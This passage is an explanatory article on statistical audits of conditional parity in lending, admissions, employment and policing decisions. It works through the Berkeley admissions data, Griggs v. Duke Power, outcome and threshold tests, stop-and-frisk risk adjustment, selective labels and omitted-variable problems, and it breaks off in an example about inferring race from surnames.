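# Testing conditional parity from observed decisions: why conditional independence is hard to detect and what an audit can conclude

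## Conditional parity and what decision records show

Conditional parity is a standard for judging whether decisions treat groups alike. A decision meets the standard when, among people who match on the characteristics that may legitimately count, membership in a protected group, such as a race or sex, does not change the probability of any result. The standard applies to loans, hiring, university admissions, insurance prices and the output of machine-learning systems. A regulator, journalist or outside researcher often cannot inspect the rule that produced the decisions, and may have to work out whether parity held using only a file of past decisions and some facts about each person.

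For example, a bank that handles personal loan applications records a decision D for each applicant, which is 1 if it approved the loan and 0 if it refused. It also records a protected attribute A, here sex, with 1 for women and 0 for men, and the legitimate covariates X on which it may base its decision, which are income, existing debt and credit history. For approved applicants there is eventually an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. For refused applicants Y stays blank, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Applicants with the same X, or with values of X in the same bin, form a stratum.

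### The definition

The term comes from Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. They start from how a complaint of discrimination works. A woman at a consulting firm who complains of sex discrimination compares herself with the men in her position, and leaves the other men at the firm out of it. By choosing that comparison she accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. So a claim of discrimination is incomplete until it specifies both the protected attribute and the attributes on which the decision-maker may differentiate. In the notation of the loan example, their condition is

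L(D | A=1, X=x) = L(D | A=0, X=x) for every x,

where L stands for "the distribution of". Statisticians also write this as D ⊥ A | X, or "D is independent of A given X". Someone who already knows an applicant's income, debt and credit history learns nothing more about the bank's decision by finding out the applicant's sex. Other authors, among them Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call the same condition conditional demographic parity or conditional statistical parity.

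For a yes-or-no decision, the comparison at each x comes down to one number, the conditional gap:

Δ(x) = P(D=1 | A=1, X=x) − P(D=1 | A=0, X=x).

If the bank approves 60% of women and 70% of men in some stratum x, then Δ(x) = −0.10. Because D takes only two values, the approval rate determines the refusal rate, so groups with equal approval rates have the same distribution of decisions. Conditional parity therefore holds exactly when Δ(x) = 0 at every x.

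Equal approval rates are no longer enough for parity when the decision has a third possible value. Suppose the bank can also refer an application to a senior officer. It might approve 60% of both sexes in a stratum, then refuse the remaining women and refer the remaining men. Grazioso and colleagues point out that when there are several possible decisions, parity requires equal rates for each one.

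The problem is worse for prices and scores, because it is natural to compare their averages. Suppose the bank charges every man in a stratum 8% interest, half the women 6%, and the other half 10%. The averages are equal, yet half the women pay more than any man does. Average ranks can also match when one group fills both ends of a list and the other fills the middle. *On Affine and Conjugate Nonparametric Regression* (2017) gives a sharper counterexample, in which neither of two variables shifts the other's conditional average, yet they add up to exactly zero half of the time. Independent variables of that kind would never do so. Ritov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions. If a decision satisfies their condition, so does anything computed from it. For example, if interest rates satisfy parity, so does whether a rate is above 9%. In the bank example, no man pays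 more than 9% and half the women do, so the rates do not satisfy parity.

Exact equality is a demanding standard for real decisions, and Ritov and colleagues also define an approximate version, which uses a measure of distance between two distributions and a tolerance ε. The decision satisfies ε-conditional parity at x if the distributions for any two groups are at most ε apart. One common distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the size of Δ(x), so a tolerance of 0.02 means approval rates within two percentage points of each other. For the tolerance to hold at every x, it must hold in the stratum with the largest gap, and Grazioso and colleagues accordingly score a system by its largest disparity across groups and strata. The definition does not determine ε, so someone has to decide how large a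 gap is tolerable.

Two well-known fairness standards are special cases of conditional parity. Demographic parity is conditional parity with nothing held fixed, so the bank must approve the same share of women as of men. Equalized odds is conditional parity with the outcome Y held fixed, so women and men must have the same chance of approval among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would not. Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that requires this only among people who would repay. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, derive equalized odds from conditional parity in the same way.

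The standards can disagree. A bank that lends to exactly those who will repay satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity whenever repayment rates differ between the sexes. Ritov and colleagues make a similar point about policing. They quote an American Civil Liberties Union figure that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. This disparity violates demographic parity, but it cannot by itself establish that police targeted Black people, because the comparison does not control for cannabis use.

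### Berkeley, 1973

The classic illustration of why conditioning matters is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications for fall 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If both sexes had had the same admission rate, about 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

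But departments made most of these decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible, comparing the sexes in the 85 where they could. Four departments had admitted fewer women than chance could easily explain, with a combined deficit of 26 women. Six had admitted too few men, with a combined deficit of 64. The overall shortfall of 277 women had largely disappeared in the comparison by department.

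Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues redid the calculation by department, multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied to it. The expected total across departments was about 1,433 women admitted. The actual total was 1,493, so the disparity now favored women.

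The six largest departments illustrate the pattern. The figures below come from the textbook *Statistics* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998). The last column gives the conditional gap, where X is the department and group 1 is women.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
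| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | −15 |

Women are 15 points behind overall but no more than 4 points behind in any department. For a fairer summary, Freedman and colleagues weight each department's rates for both sexes by its total number of applicants and get averages of 39% for men and 43% for women. But nearly all of this four-point difference comes from department 1, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both averages are about 33%.

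Even after conditioning on department, Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified, and they say that testing this assumption would have met enormous practical difficulties. The admission figures also cannot settle whether it is fair to hold department fixed, which is a matter of judgement.

### Testing for parity

The table shows the gaps in one batch of decisions. Even a bank or university with no disparity in its underlying chances will usually produce some gap in a finite batch, just as two fair coins tossed many times rarely land heads equally often. A statistical test is a procedure for deciding whether the observed gap is too large to attribute to luck.

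The test's null hypothesis is that conditional parity holds. The auditor uses the data to compute a p-value, which is the probability, if parity holds, of a result at least as far from parity as the one observed. The auditor rejects parity if the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 5%. Rejecting parity when it holds is a false alarm, and the level is the highest false alarm rate the test is designed to allow. Failing to reject parity when it does not hold is a missed disparity. The test's power is the probability that it detects a disparity when there is one, and it depends on the size of the disparity and the amount of data.

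Suppose one stratum of the loan file holds 100 men and 100 women, and the bank approved 70 of the men and 60 of the women. The standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.14 for this ten-point gap, so a test at the 5% level does not reject parity. With 500 of each sex and the same approval rates, the p-value falls below 0.001.

The smaller file has too few applicants to show whether the bank treats the sexes alike. If the true approval rates are 70% for men and 60% for women, a test on 100 men and 100 women detects the difference only about 32% of the time, compared with about 91% for 500 of each. A 95% confidence interval for the gap in the smaller file (a range built to contain the true gap in 95% of samples) runs from roughly 23 percentage points against women to 3 points in their favour. Those data are compatible with both parity and a very serious disparity. To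 support a claim of approximate parity, the auditor needs the whole interval to lie within the tolerance ε, which is a much stronger result than a failure to reject parity.

Real strata are often smaller than this. An example screen in *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess the fairness of AI credit predictions, has 81 men and 15 women in the stratum of people employed for more than four years. With groups of that size, a test would detect a true difference between 70% and 60% roughly one time in eight. Bickel and colleagues judged the evidence for or against bias in Berkeley's smallest departments "really worthless".

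Running many tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A 5% test on 85 even-handed departments would raise about four on average. In the Berkeley department with the strongest disparity against women, chance alone would produce a result that extreme only 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues found that department by looking through 85, and the chance that at least one of the 85 would look that bad is about 57 in 1,000.

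*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests whether rankings are independent of protected attributes given task-relevant features. It treats p-values of 0.05 or less as strong evidence against the null hypothesis and larger ones as "little evidence against" it, rather than as evidence for parity.

### Parity in the records and the rule behind them

Conditional parity describes the pattern of decisions and does not establish that the bank's rule ignores sex. Ritov and colleagues call that second property functional blindness. A rule is functionally blind if changing the protected attribute while keeping every other input the same never changes the result. Bickel and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 1975, using "bias" for an association between sex and admission and "discrimination" for decisions influenced by an applicant's sex when sex had no bearing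 on their qualifications.

When X contains every input to the rule other than A, blindness and conditional parity are nearly equivalent. A blind rule then gives the same result to everyone with the same X, so parity holds. Conversely, if the rule treats women and men with the same X differently, the difference will appear at any such value of X where both sexes are present.

When the file is incomplete, either property can hold without the other. Suppose the bank's officers also score each applicant in an interview but don't record the score in the file. They require 50 points from men and 60 from women, and women score ten points higher in every stratum. Approval rates then match and Δ(x) is zero in every stratum, although the rule holds women to a higher standard. If the officers instead required the same score from everyone, with the same interview scores, a gap in favour of women would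 appear even though the rule doesn't use sex.

Blindness is also a weak guarantee, because a rule can ignore race and still rely on postcode, which is nearly the same thing in a segregated city. Parity given postcode is then easy to satisfy and, as Ritov and colleagues observe, meaningless, since an auditor who includes postcode in X has already permitted the bank to differentiate by it.

An auditor with the bank's file has three separate difficulties, and solving one does not help with the others. The file may lack something the officers used, such as the interview score, and adding more applicants will not supply it. Even a complete file covers a finite number of applicants. If it gives income to the cent, hardly any two of them share the same x, and without further assumptions no test can both hold its false positive rate to the chosen level and have useful power. An auditor who responds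 by averaging the gap over all applicants can miss disparities that cancel out, such as one against women at low incomes and one against men at high incomes.

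## Choosing what to hold fixed, and what later outcomes add

The bank's auditor has to choose X before testing, and the choice determines which applicants the test compares. With income held fixed, the test compares women and men who earn the same. Adding postcode narrows the comparison to people who earn the same and live in the same area, so the result excludes any disparity that comes from treating areas differently. The relevant comparison depends on which differences between applicants justify treating them differently.

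Holding too few covariates fixed can make an even-handed decision-maker look biased, as Berkeley did until Bickel and colleagues compared applicants within departments. But if X includes something that should not have influenced the decision, holding it fixed hides the harm it did and can make a biased decision-maker look even-handed. Statisticians call this included-variable bias. It is an easy mistake to make because controlling for everything in the file seems careful.

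### The diploma at Duke Power

The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements held back Black workers more than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement had much to do with performing the job well. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group without adequate justification, and disparate treatment when the discrimination is deliberate.

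Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a small model. Half the employees are Black (A=1) and half are white (A=0). Half of them hold a diploma (H=1). Each has a level of experience E between 0 and 1, which is the share of colleagues who have been there for less time, and experience is unrelated to race or diploma. The chance of promotion is

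P(D=1 | E, H) = E × H.

Nobody without a diploma gets promoted, and among diploma holders the chance of promotion rises with experience. Race affects promotion only through ρ, the correlation between being Black and holding a diploma, which is negative here. A share (1+ρ)/2 of Black employees and (1−ρ)/2 of white employees hold a diploma.

An auditor who holds both experience and diploma fixed finds a gap of exactly zero everywhere, since the formula for promotion doesn't contain race. An auditor who holds only experience fixed gets

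Δ(E) = E(1+ρ)/2 − E(1−ρ)/2 = ρE,

which averages to ρ/2 over all employees. If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas. An employee with middling experience then has a 15% chance of promotion if Black and a 35% chance if white. The company can make this 20-point gap vanish by persuading the auditor to add one column to X. More data would not bring it back, and neither would a better regression. Jung and colleagues show that even a correctly specified regression with the diploma included gives race a coefficient that tends to zero.

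Redlining, the practice of refusing loans in neighborhoods with many minority residents, can disappear from an audit in the same way. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants have identical finances, but 800 of the Black applicants and only 200 of the white applicants live in a district where the bank refuses everybody. Elsewhere the bank approves 70% of applicants of either race, so it approves 140 Black applicants and 560 white applicants in total. If the auditor adds district to X, the gap in approval rates is zero both inside and outside the district.

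Whether a variable like the diploma belongs in X depends on the complaint. Suppose a Black employee with a diploma believes that her managers passed her over because of her race. The right comparison is with white employees who match her on everything the managers considered, including the diploma. A "kitchen sink" regression attempts this comparison by controlling for every available covariate. Jung and colleagues describe it as the standard statistical test for disparate treatment, though a plaintiff typically also needs documentary evidence of motive to win in court. The complaint in *Griggs* was about the diploma requirement itself, which a comparison between employees with the same diploma status cannot assess.

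### The argument over postcode

The diploma is a fairly easy case, because the Court had already found that it had little bearing on the work. Postcode is harder. Ritov and colleagues describe a long-running argument over car insurance in the United States, where companies have for decades charged drivers more in mostly minority neighborhoods. Insurers say that accidents are more likely there. If that is true, an auditor who doesn't hold postcode fixed will accuse a company of discrimination when it is only charging for risk. Consumer advocates suspect that insurers use postcode as a stand-in for race, to get around laws against discriminatory pricing. If they are right, holding postcode fixed will hide the discrimination from the auditor.

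A neighborhood may have more accidents, and an insurer may still charge its residents more than those accidents warrant. An audit that leaves postcode out then overstates the unjustified disparity, while one that controls for it finds no disparity. Jung and colleagues similarly concede that, in *Griggs*, a diploma probably does predict job performance a little among employees with equal experience. Classifying such variables as either "legitimate" or "illegitimate" gives the wrong answer either way, so the auditor needs to know how much weight each one deserves.

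US law sets a standard for justifying some decisions, though the standard is in dispute. An employer whose practice causes a disparity must show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now reads this as requiring only a rational link to a valid business purpose. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the office's opinion neither amends the statute nor ends private claims. In lending, a federal rule effective 21 July 2026 eliminated the disparate-impact test, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organizations sued over the change on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

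### The outcome test

Later outcomes give the auditor some evidence about what a decision-maker was justified in doing. The simplest way to use them is the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares success rates across groups among the people who were approved. If a bank demands more of women than of men, the women it approves should repay more often. The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't have to choose X, or even know what the loan officers saw.

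The outcome test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, whatever their race. Half of its approved white borrowers have exactly a 90% chance and the other half are certain to repay, so 95% of them repay. Among its approved Black borrowers, one in ten has a 90% chance and the rest are certain to repay, so 99% repay. An auditor applying the outcome test would conclude that Black applicants faced a higher approval threshold, even though the threshold was the same for everyone.

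The bar determines how risky the *marginal* borrowers are, meaning those who only just got in. The average repayment rate also includes everyone who cleared the bar comfortably, and the two groups may have different numbers of such people. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can hide a double standard or make one appear where there is none. For example, a lender might require a 95% chance of repayment from Black applicants but only 90% from white applicants. If every approved Black borrower has exactly a 95% chance, and approved white borrowers average 95%, both groups repay at the same rate and the lender passes the test.

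Among pedestrians whom New York police stopped in 2010 and 2011, an estimated 2.7% of white people were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. Under the outcome test, these rates suggest that officers stopped minority pedestrians on weaker evidence. On their own, the rates are weak evidence of bias, because they could differ even if officers applied the same standard to every group, and officers may also have had legitimate reasons for a stop other than a suspected weapon.

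One response is to estimate the threshold itself. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) do this with a threshold test in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They model a police officer who estimates the chance that a driver is carrying contraband and searches the car if that chance exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race. The records contain a search rate and a success rate for each group. They then estimate the thresholds and risk distributions that best reproduce both rates.

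Two rates per group are not enough to determine both a cut-off and a whole distribution, so the test needs further assumptions. It assumes that the distribution of risk has a particular mathematical shape. It also analyzes many police departments together, assuming that each department's distribution combines a component for the racial group with a component for the department. Applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, the test indicated that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. This finding is more credible than a comparison of success rates alone, but it depends on the assumed shape. Nobody observes what was in the cars that officers didn't search, and a differently shaped distribution might fit the same rates with different cut-offs.

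### Comparing decisions at equal risk

Jung and colleagues' risk-adjusted regression returns to comparing decisions between similar people, as conditional parity does, but replaces the long list of covariates with a single number, the estimated chance that the decision would achieve its purpose. Its best-known application is to 2.2 million pedestrian stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2011 under the city's stop-and-frisk policy. An officer could frisk a stopped person, patting down their outer clothing, if the officer believed the person had a weapon. Here D is 1 if the officer frisked the person, and Y is 1 if a frisk finds a weapon.

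First, the analyst takes the frisks from 2008 and 2009, for which Y is known, and fits a model that predicts whether a frisk finds a weapon. The model can use everything officers recorded before the frisk, including the place, the suspected crime and the stated reasons for the stop. Next, the analyst applies the model to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not, which gives each person an estimated risk r. Finally, the analyst fits a regression of the frisk decision on race and risk alone:

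log-odds of a frisk = θ(A) + g(r).

The odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The function g describes how frisking rises with risk, and the difference in θ between two groups measures how differently officers treated people who were equally likely to be armed.

Under this method, a covariate counts only as far as it predicts the outcome, which gives auditors a way to resolve the dispute over whether to hold postcode fixed. If living in an area makes a weapon, an accident or a default more likely, the risk estimate will reflect that. A variable that tracks race and predicts little else will barely change the estimate, so it cannot explain away a disparity.

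Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table compares the odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians with those for white pedestrians, holding different variables fixed.

| Held fixed | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded covariates (ordinary regression) | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
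| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Holding risk fixed makes the disparity larger than the raw one, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Most of the raw disparity disappears in the ordinary regression, but this doesn't show that it was justified. That regression controls for things like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more for some races than others and which poorly predicted whether anyone had a weapon.

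To compare the two regressions, a simulation used the real records to generate ten million artificial stops in which the probability of a frisk did not depend explicitly on race, so there was no disparate treatment. Yet at equal risk, Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had, and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.7 times the odds, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, responded to factors that had little to do with weapons. On a sample of 100,000 of these stops, ordinary regression found roughly equal treatment, and risk-adjusted regression recovered the disparities almost exactly. Both results are correct, because the first regression measures disparate treatment and the second measures disparate impact. An auditor who uses the first to assess disparate impact would miss these disparities and repeat the mistake from *Griggs*.

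The method still requires a judgment about what is legitimate, since it treats the chance of finding a weapon as the only good reason for a frisk. A police department might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighborhoods. The last row of the table partly addresses this argument by also holding fixed the precinct and the type of place. With these controls, the Hispanic disparity shrinks and the Black disparity stays about the same. But adding location can reintroduce included-variable bias, so this row may understate the disparities.

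A single ratio also leaves out how the disparities vary with risk. At every level of risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians. At low risk, they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, and at high risk they did the reverse. Risk itself seems to have affected frisk decisions surprisingly little. Even the lowest-risk people had more than a 40% chance of being frisked, and even the highest-risk people had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon.

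The first step is probably the weakest. The model estimates risk using people whom officers chose to frisk, then predicts it for people they did not frisk. If officers noticed suspicious answers but did not record them on the form, the model will overstate the risk of the people they did not frisk. This possibility calls for a sensitivity analysis.

### When outcomes are missing for the people refused

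That difficulty, which researchers call the selective labels problem, affects nearly every use of outcomes, including the bank's repayment records. Suppose 1,000 women apply, the bank approves 600, and 540 of those repay. An auditor checking equal opportunity needs the approval rate among all women who would repay if approved. If none of the 400 refused women would have repaid, the bank approved all 540 good borrowers, or 100%. If all 400 would have repaid, it approved 540 out of 940, or 57%. The bank's records are consistent with any rate in this range, and ten times as many applications would not narrow it.

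In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that the auditor pay to obtain the missing outcomes. The auditor can override a refusal, have the bank make the loan, and observe whether the borrower repays. Examining a refused applicant's details costs a small fixed amount, and the loan itself costs something only if the borrower defaults. The auditor must determine, at the lowest expected cost, whether a rule's disparity, measured by equalized odds, is at most some tolerance γ or exceeds γ + ε.

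Lending to every refused applicant until every group has enough outcomes wastes money, because defaults pile up in the large group while the auditor waits for enough people from a small one. Das and colleagues design a procedure whose cost for each group depends only on refusals within that group, and they prove that no procedure can do much better without further assumptions. On standard datasets, their algorithms cost around 50% less than the natural alternatives. The cost can still be high, since it grows with 1/ε², so detecting a disparity half as large costs about four times as much. If the auditor is willing to assume that applicants' characteristics follow distributions of a known type, and that likely repayers and likely defaulters are different enough, the number of defaults the auditor has to pay for no longer grows with 1/ε², though the smaller cost of examining applications still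 does.

Few auditors can make a bank issue loans it would otherwise refuse. Some decisions also never produce clear evidence of whether they were correct. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) addresses this problem with a machine-learning method for assessing human decisions when labels for the correct decision are scarce.

### What lenient judges reveal

Sometimes the records already contain something close to an experiment. In the United States, a judge often decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Some released defendants miss court or get arrested again, and nobody knows how many detained defendants would have. But in some cities, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants, and some release many more than others.

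In an invented example, three judges decide whether to release defendants of one race. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the strictest judge releases 700, of whom 140 go on to misbehave. The second releases 800, of whom 176 misbehave, and the most lenient releases 900, of whom 216 misbehave.

If the second judge releases everyone the first would, plus 100 more, those extra 100 people account for the 36 extra cases of misconduct. Their misconduct rate is 36%, compared with the strict judge's average of 20%. These are the marginal defendants, the group the outcome test should compare across races. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this idea in Miami and Philadelphia. They found that marginal white defendants misbehaved more often than marginal Black defendants, so judges had released white defendants at higher levels of risk. The bias was larger among inexperienced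 and part-time judges.

The same numbers can also be used to estimate the missing outcomes. The misconduct rate among released defendants rises from 20% to 22% to 24% as the judges get more lenient, and if the trend continues, a judge who released everybody would see a rate of 26%. So about 260 of the 1,000 defendants would misbehave if released, and 740 would not. The strict judge released 140 of the 260, or 54%, and 560 of the 740, or 76%. Repeating the calculation for the other race lets an auditor compare release rates among people who would have behaved alike.

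Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied this method to New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to disparate impact, and the rest to differences in misconduct risk. Their estimate depends on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, and on the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone. The further the extrapolation extends beyond the observed release rates, the less reliable it is, so it helps if some judges already release nearly everyone.

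Researchers also disagree about whether eventual behavior is the right thing to hold fixed. Jung and colleagues argue that it is not, because comparisons of this kind also suffer from infra-marginality. Suppose a lender again requires a 90% chance of repayment from everyone, and each applicant is either certain to repay or 80% likely to. If 90 of 100 white applicants are certain to repay, 98 would repay on average, and the lender approves 90 of those 98, or 92%. If 50 of 100 Black applicants are certain to repay, 90 would repay on average, and the lender approves 50 of those 90, or 56%. Approval rates among applicants who would repay therefore differ by 36 points, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

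Arnold and colleagues would count that gap as disparate impact because the lender turned away 40 Black applicants who would have repaid and only 8 white ones. But the lender could not tell those 40 people from the 10 who would have defaulted. That uncertainty is a good enough reason to refuse them if the auditor holds estimated risk fixed, but not if the auditor holds the outcome fixed.

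## Checking what the records leave out

After deciding what to hold fixed, an auditor still has to check whether the file can answer the question. One way is to imagine a file with unlimited applicants in every stratum, so that chance doesn't affect the results. Statisticians call the answer identifiable if that file would determine it. If two different answers could produce exactly the same unlimited file, the answer is not identifiable, and collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

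Parity given the recorded X is identifiable wherever both groups appear. With enough men and women at some x, the auditor can measure Δ(x) as precisely as needed. It is harder to learn whether the bank's rule uses sex when applicants match on everything the bank legitimately considered, because the auditor can make that comparison only if the file contains all of those things.

### Two rules, one set of records

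Take a stratum in which the bank approves 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. A rule that uses group membership would fit these figures, for example by approving a random 60% of one group and a random 50% of the other. But the bank might instead ignore group membership and look at an unrecorded factor U, such as whether the applicant has savings. Say it approves 80% of applicants with savings (U=1) and 30% of those without (U=0), whatever their group. If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have savings, the approval rates are

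group 0: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

group 1: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

The two rules produce the same records, so no test on those records can distinguish them. An auditor who attributes the ten-point gap to group membership when savings explain it is wrong because of omitted-variable bias.

The same problem can hide a penalty, as the unrecorded interview scores did earlier. In the next stratum, the bank approves members of group 1 ten percentage points less often than members of group 0 with the same savings status, but a larger share of group 1 has savings.

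| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Have savings | 50% | 70% |
| Approved, with savings | 80% | 70% |
| Approved, without savings | 30% | 20% |
| Approved overall | 55% | 55% |

Conditional parity given the recorded X holds exactly here, and every member of group 1 still faces a penalty. When the penalty is the same at each value of U, both examples follow one formula:

Δ(x) = penalty + (effect of U on approval) × (difference between the groups in how common U is).

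The auditor observes only the total, which is 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 in the first example and −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0 in the second.

Exact cancellation would be unlikely, but near-cancellation is enough to make an audit fail. If 68% of group 1 had savings instead of 70%, the gap in approval rates would be one percentage point, and a test at the 5% significance level would need about 39,000 applicants from each group in that stratum to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A bank that monitors approval rates by group might also deliberately bring the gap close to zero.

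### Mortgage denials with more columns

Lenders in the United States denied 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied almost nine million applications from those years, using confidential data that lenders report to regulators. Most lenders run applications through automated underwriting software from government-backed mortgage institutions. The software recommends for or against approval and is not allowed to use race or neighborhood, but the lender makes the final decision. The table shows the extra denials for each group compared with white applicants, in percentage points.

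| Held fixed | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, income, loan details, lender, county and month | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

More than three-quarters of the gap for Black applicants disappears by the last row. The gap for Asian applicants rises before it falls, so adding columns doesn't always shrink a gap. For comparison, an influential study of lending in the early 1990s, which also had detailed underwriting data, found an unexplained gap of about eight percentage points in denial rates for Black and Hispanic applicants.

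The remaining two points could reflect discrimination or factors missing from the researchers' file. Bhutta and colleagues use the software to look for such factors. With the recorded covariates held fixed, the software still recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants. Race isn't one of its inputs, so the difference must come from inputs that the file lacks, such as an applicant's cash reserves. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero.

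They also compared lenders by strictness, calling a lender strict if it often denies white applicants whose recorded characteristics would get them approved elsewhere. The strictest third of lenders had 3.8 percentage points of unexplained denials for Black applicants, and the least strict third had 0.7. Smaller reserves among Black applicants could produce this pattern, because lenders that demand larger reserves would deny more of them. Bias could produce it too. A lender that raised every Black applicant's chance of denial by a quarter would add one percentage point where the usual denial rate is 4% and four points where it is 16%. So the comparison makes it plausible that missing risk factors explain part of the gap, but it doesn't rule out discrimination.

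The lenders' records of incomplete paperwork may also reflect unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the extra denials to an incomplete application or a problem with verification. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly ten percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. If lenders give some applicants less help, controlling for whether the application was complete would hide that unequal treatment, another case of included-variable bias.

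### Overlap

In a stratum with 200 men and no women, Δ(x) is undefined because there is no approval rate for women to compare with the men's. A regression will still produce an estimate by extending the pattern from other strata, but that estimate depends on the regression's formula rather than on any woman's application in this stratum.

Auditors can see poor overlap in the records, unlike a missing factor. They usually estimate the group share e(x) for each person and look for values near 0 or 1. They can then drop the strata where one group is absent, but the conclusion will no longer cover the people in those strata. For example, if a bank puts all applicants from one neighborhood through a harsher process, and only one group lives there, dropping that neighborhood removes the people the audit was meant to protect.

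Adding covariates tends to reduce overlap. Each new column divides the strata further, so an auditor who guards against omitted variables by recording everything may end up with few people left to compare.

### Covariates with errors in them

A column can also be present but wrong. Suppose a bank checks each applicant's true income and approves 80% of those with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, regardless of sex. Among the applicants, 70% of men and 40% of women have high incomes. The income column in the auditor's file puts one applicant in five, at random, in the wrong band.

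Among people whose recorded income is high, about 90% of the men really have high incomes, compared with 73% of the women. As a result, about 76% of the men and 69% of the women in this group are approved, a gap of seven points against women. Among people whose recorded income is low, the gap is nine points. Without any control for income, it would be twelve points. Controlling for the faulty income records removes only part of the gap, so the auditor finds a disparity that the rule did not create. With more records, the auditor would estimate these misleading gaps more precisely.

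The error does not distort this comparison if the bank used the same faulty column, because an audit for unequal treatment needs the information the decision-maker had, whether or not it was true. Mortgage lenders sometimes revise an applicant's figures during verification, so even an accurate copy of the original application may differ from what the underwriter saw.

Controlling for a missing covariate through measured proxies can also make an estimate more sensitive to whatever the proxies fail to capture. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in linear regressions when the proxies are strongly associated with the exposure under study. In its example of smoking and lung cancer, recent data are more sensitive because smoking has become more divided along socioeconomic lines. Postcode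 could cause the same problem in a segregated city, where the estimate would depend on the few people whose race differs from their neighbors'.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Many files don't record race, so auditors often infer it from surnames and addresses. Suppose an auditor sorts the 1,000 applicants in a stratum into two lists of 500, and knows from census figures that 80% of the first list and 10% of the second are Black and the rest are white. The bank approved 250 people on the first list and 300 on the second.

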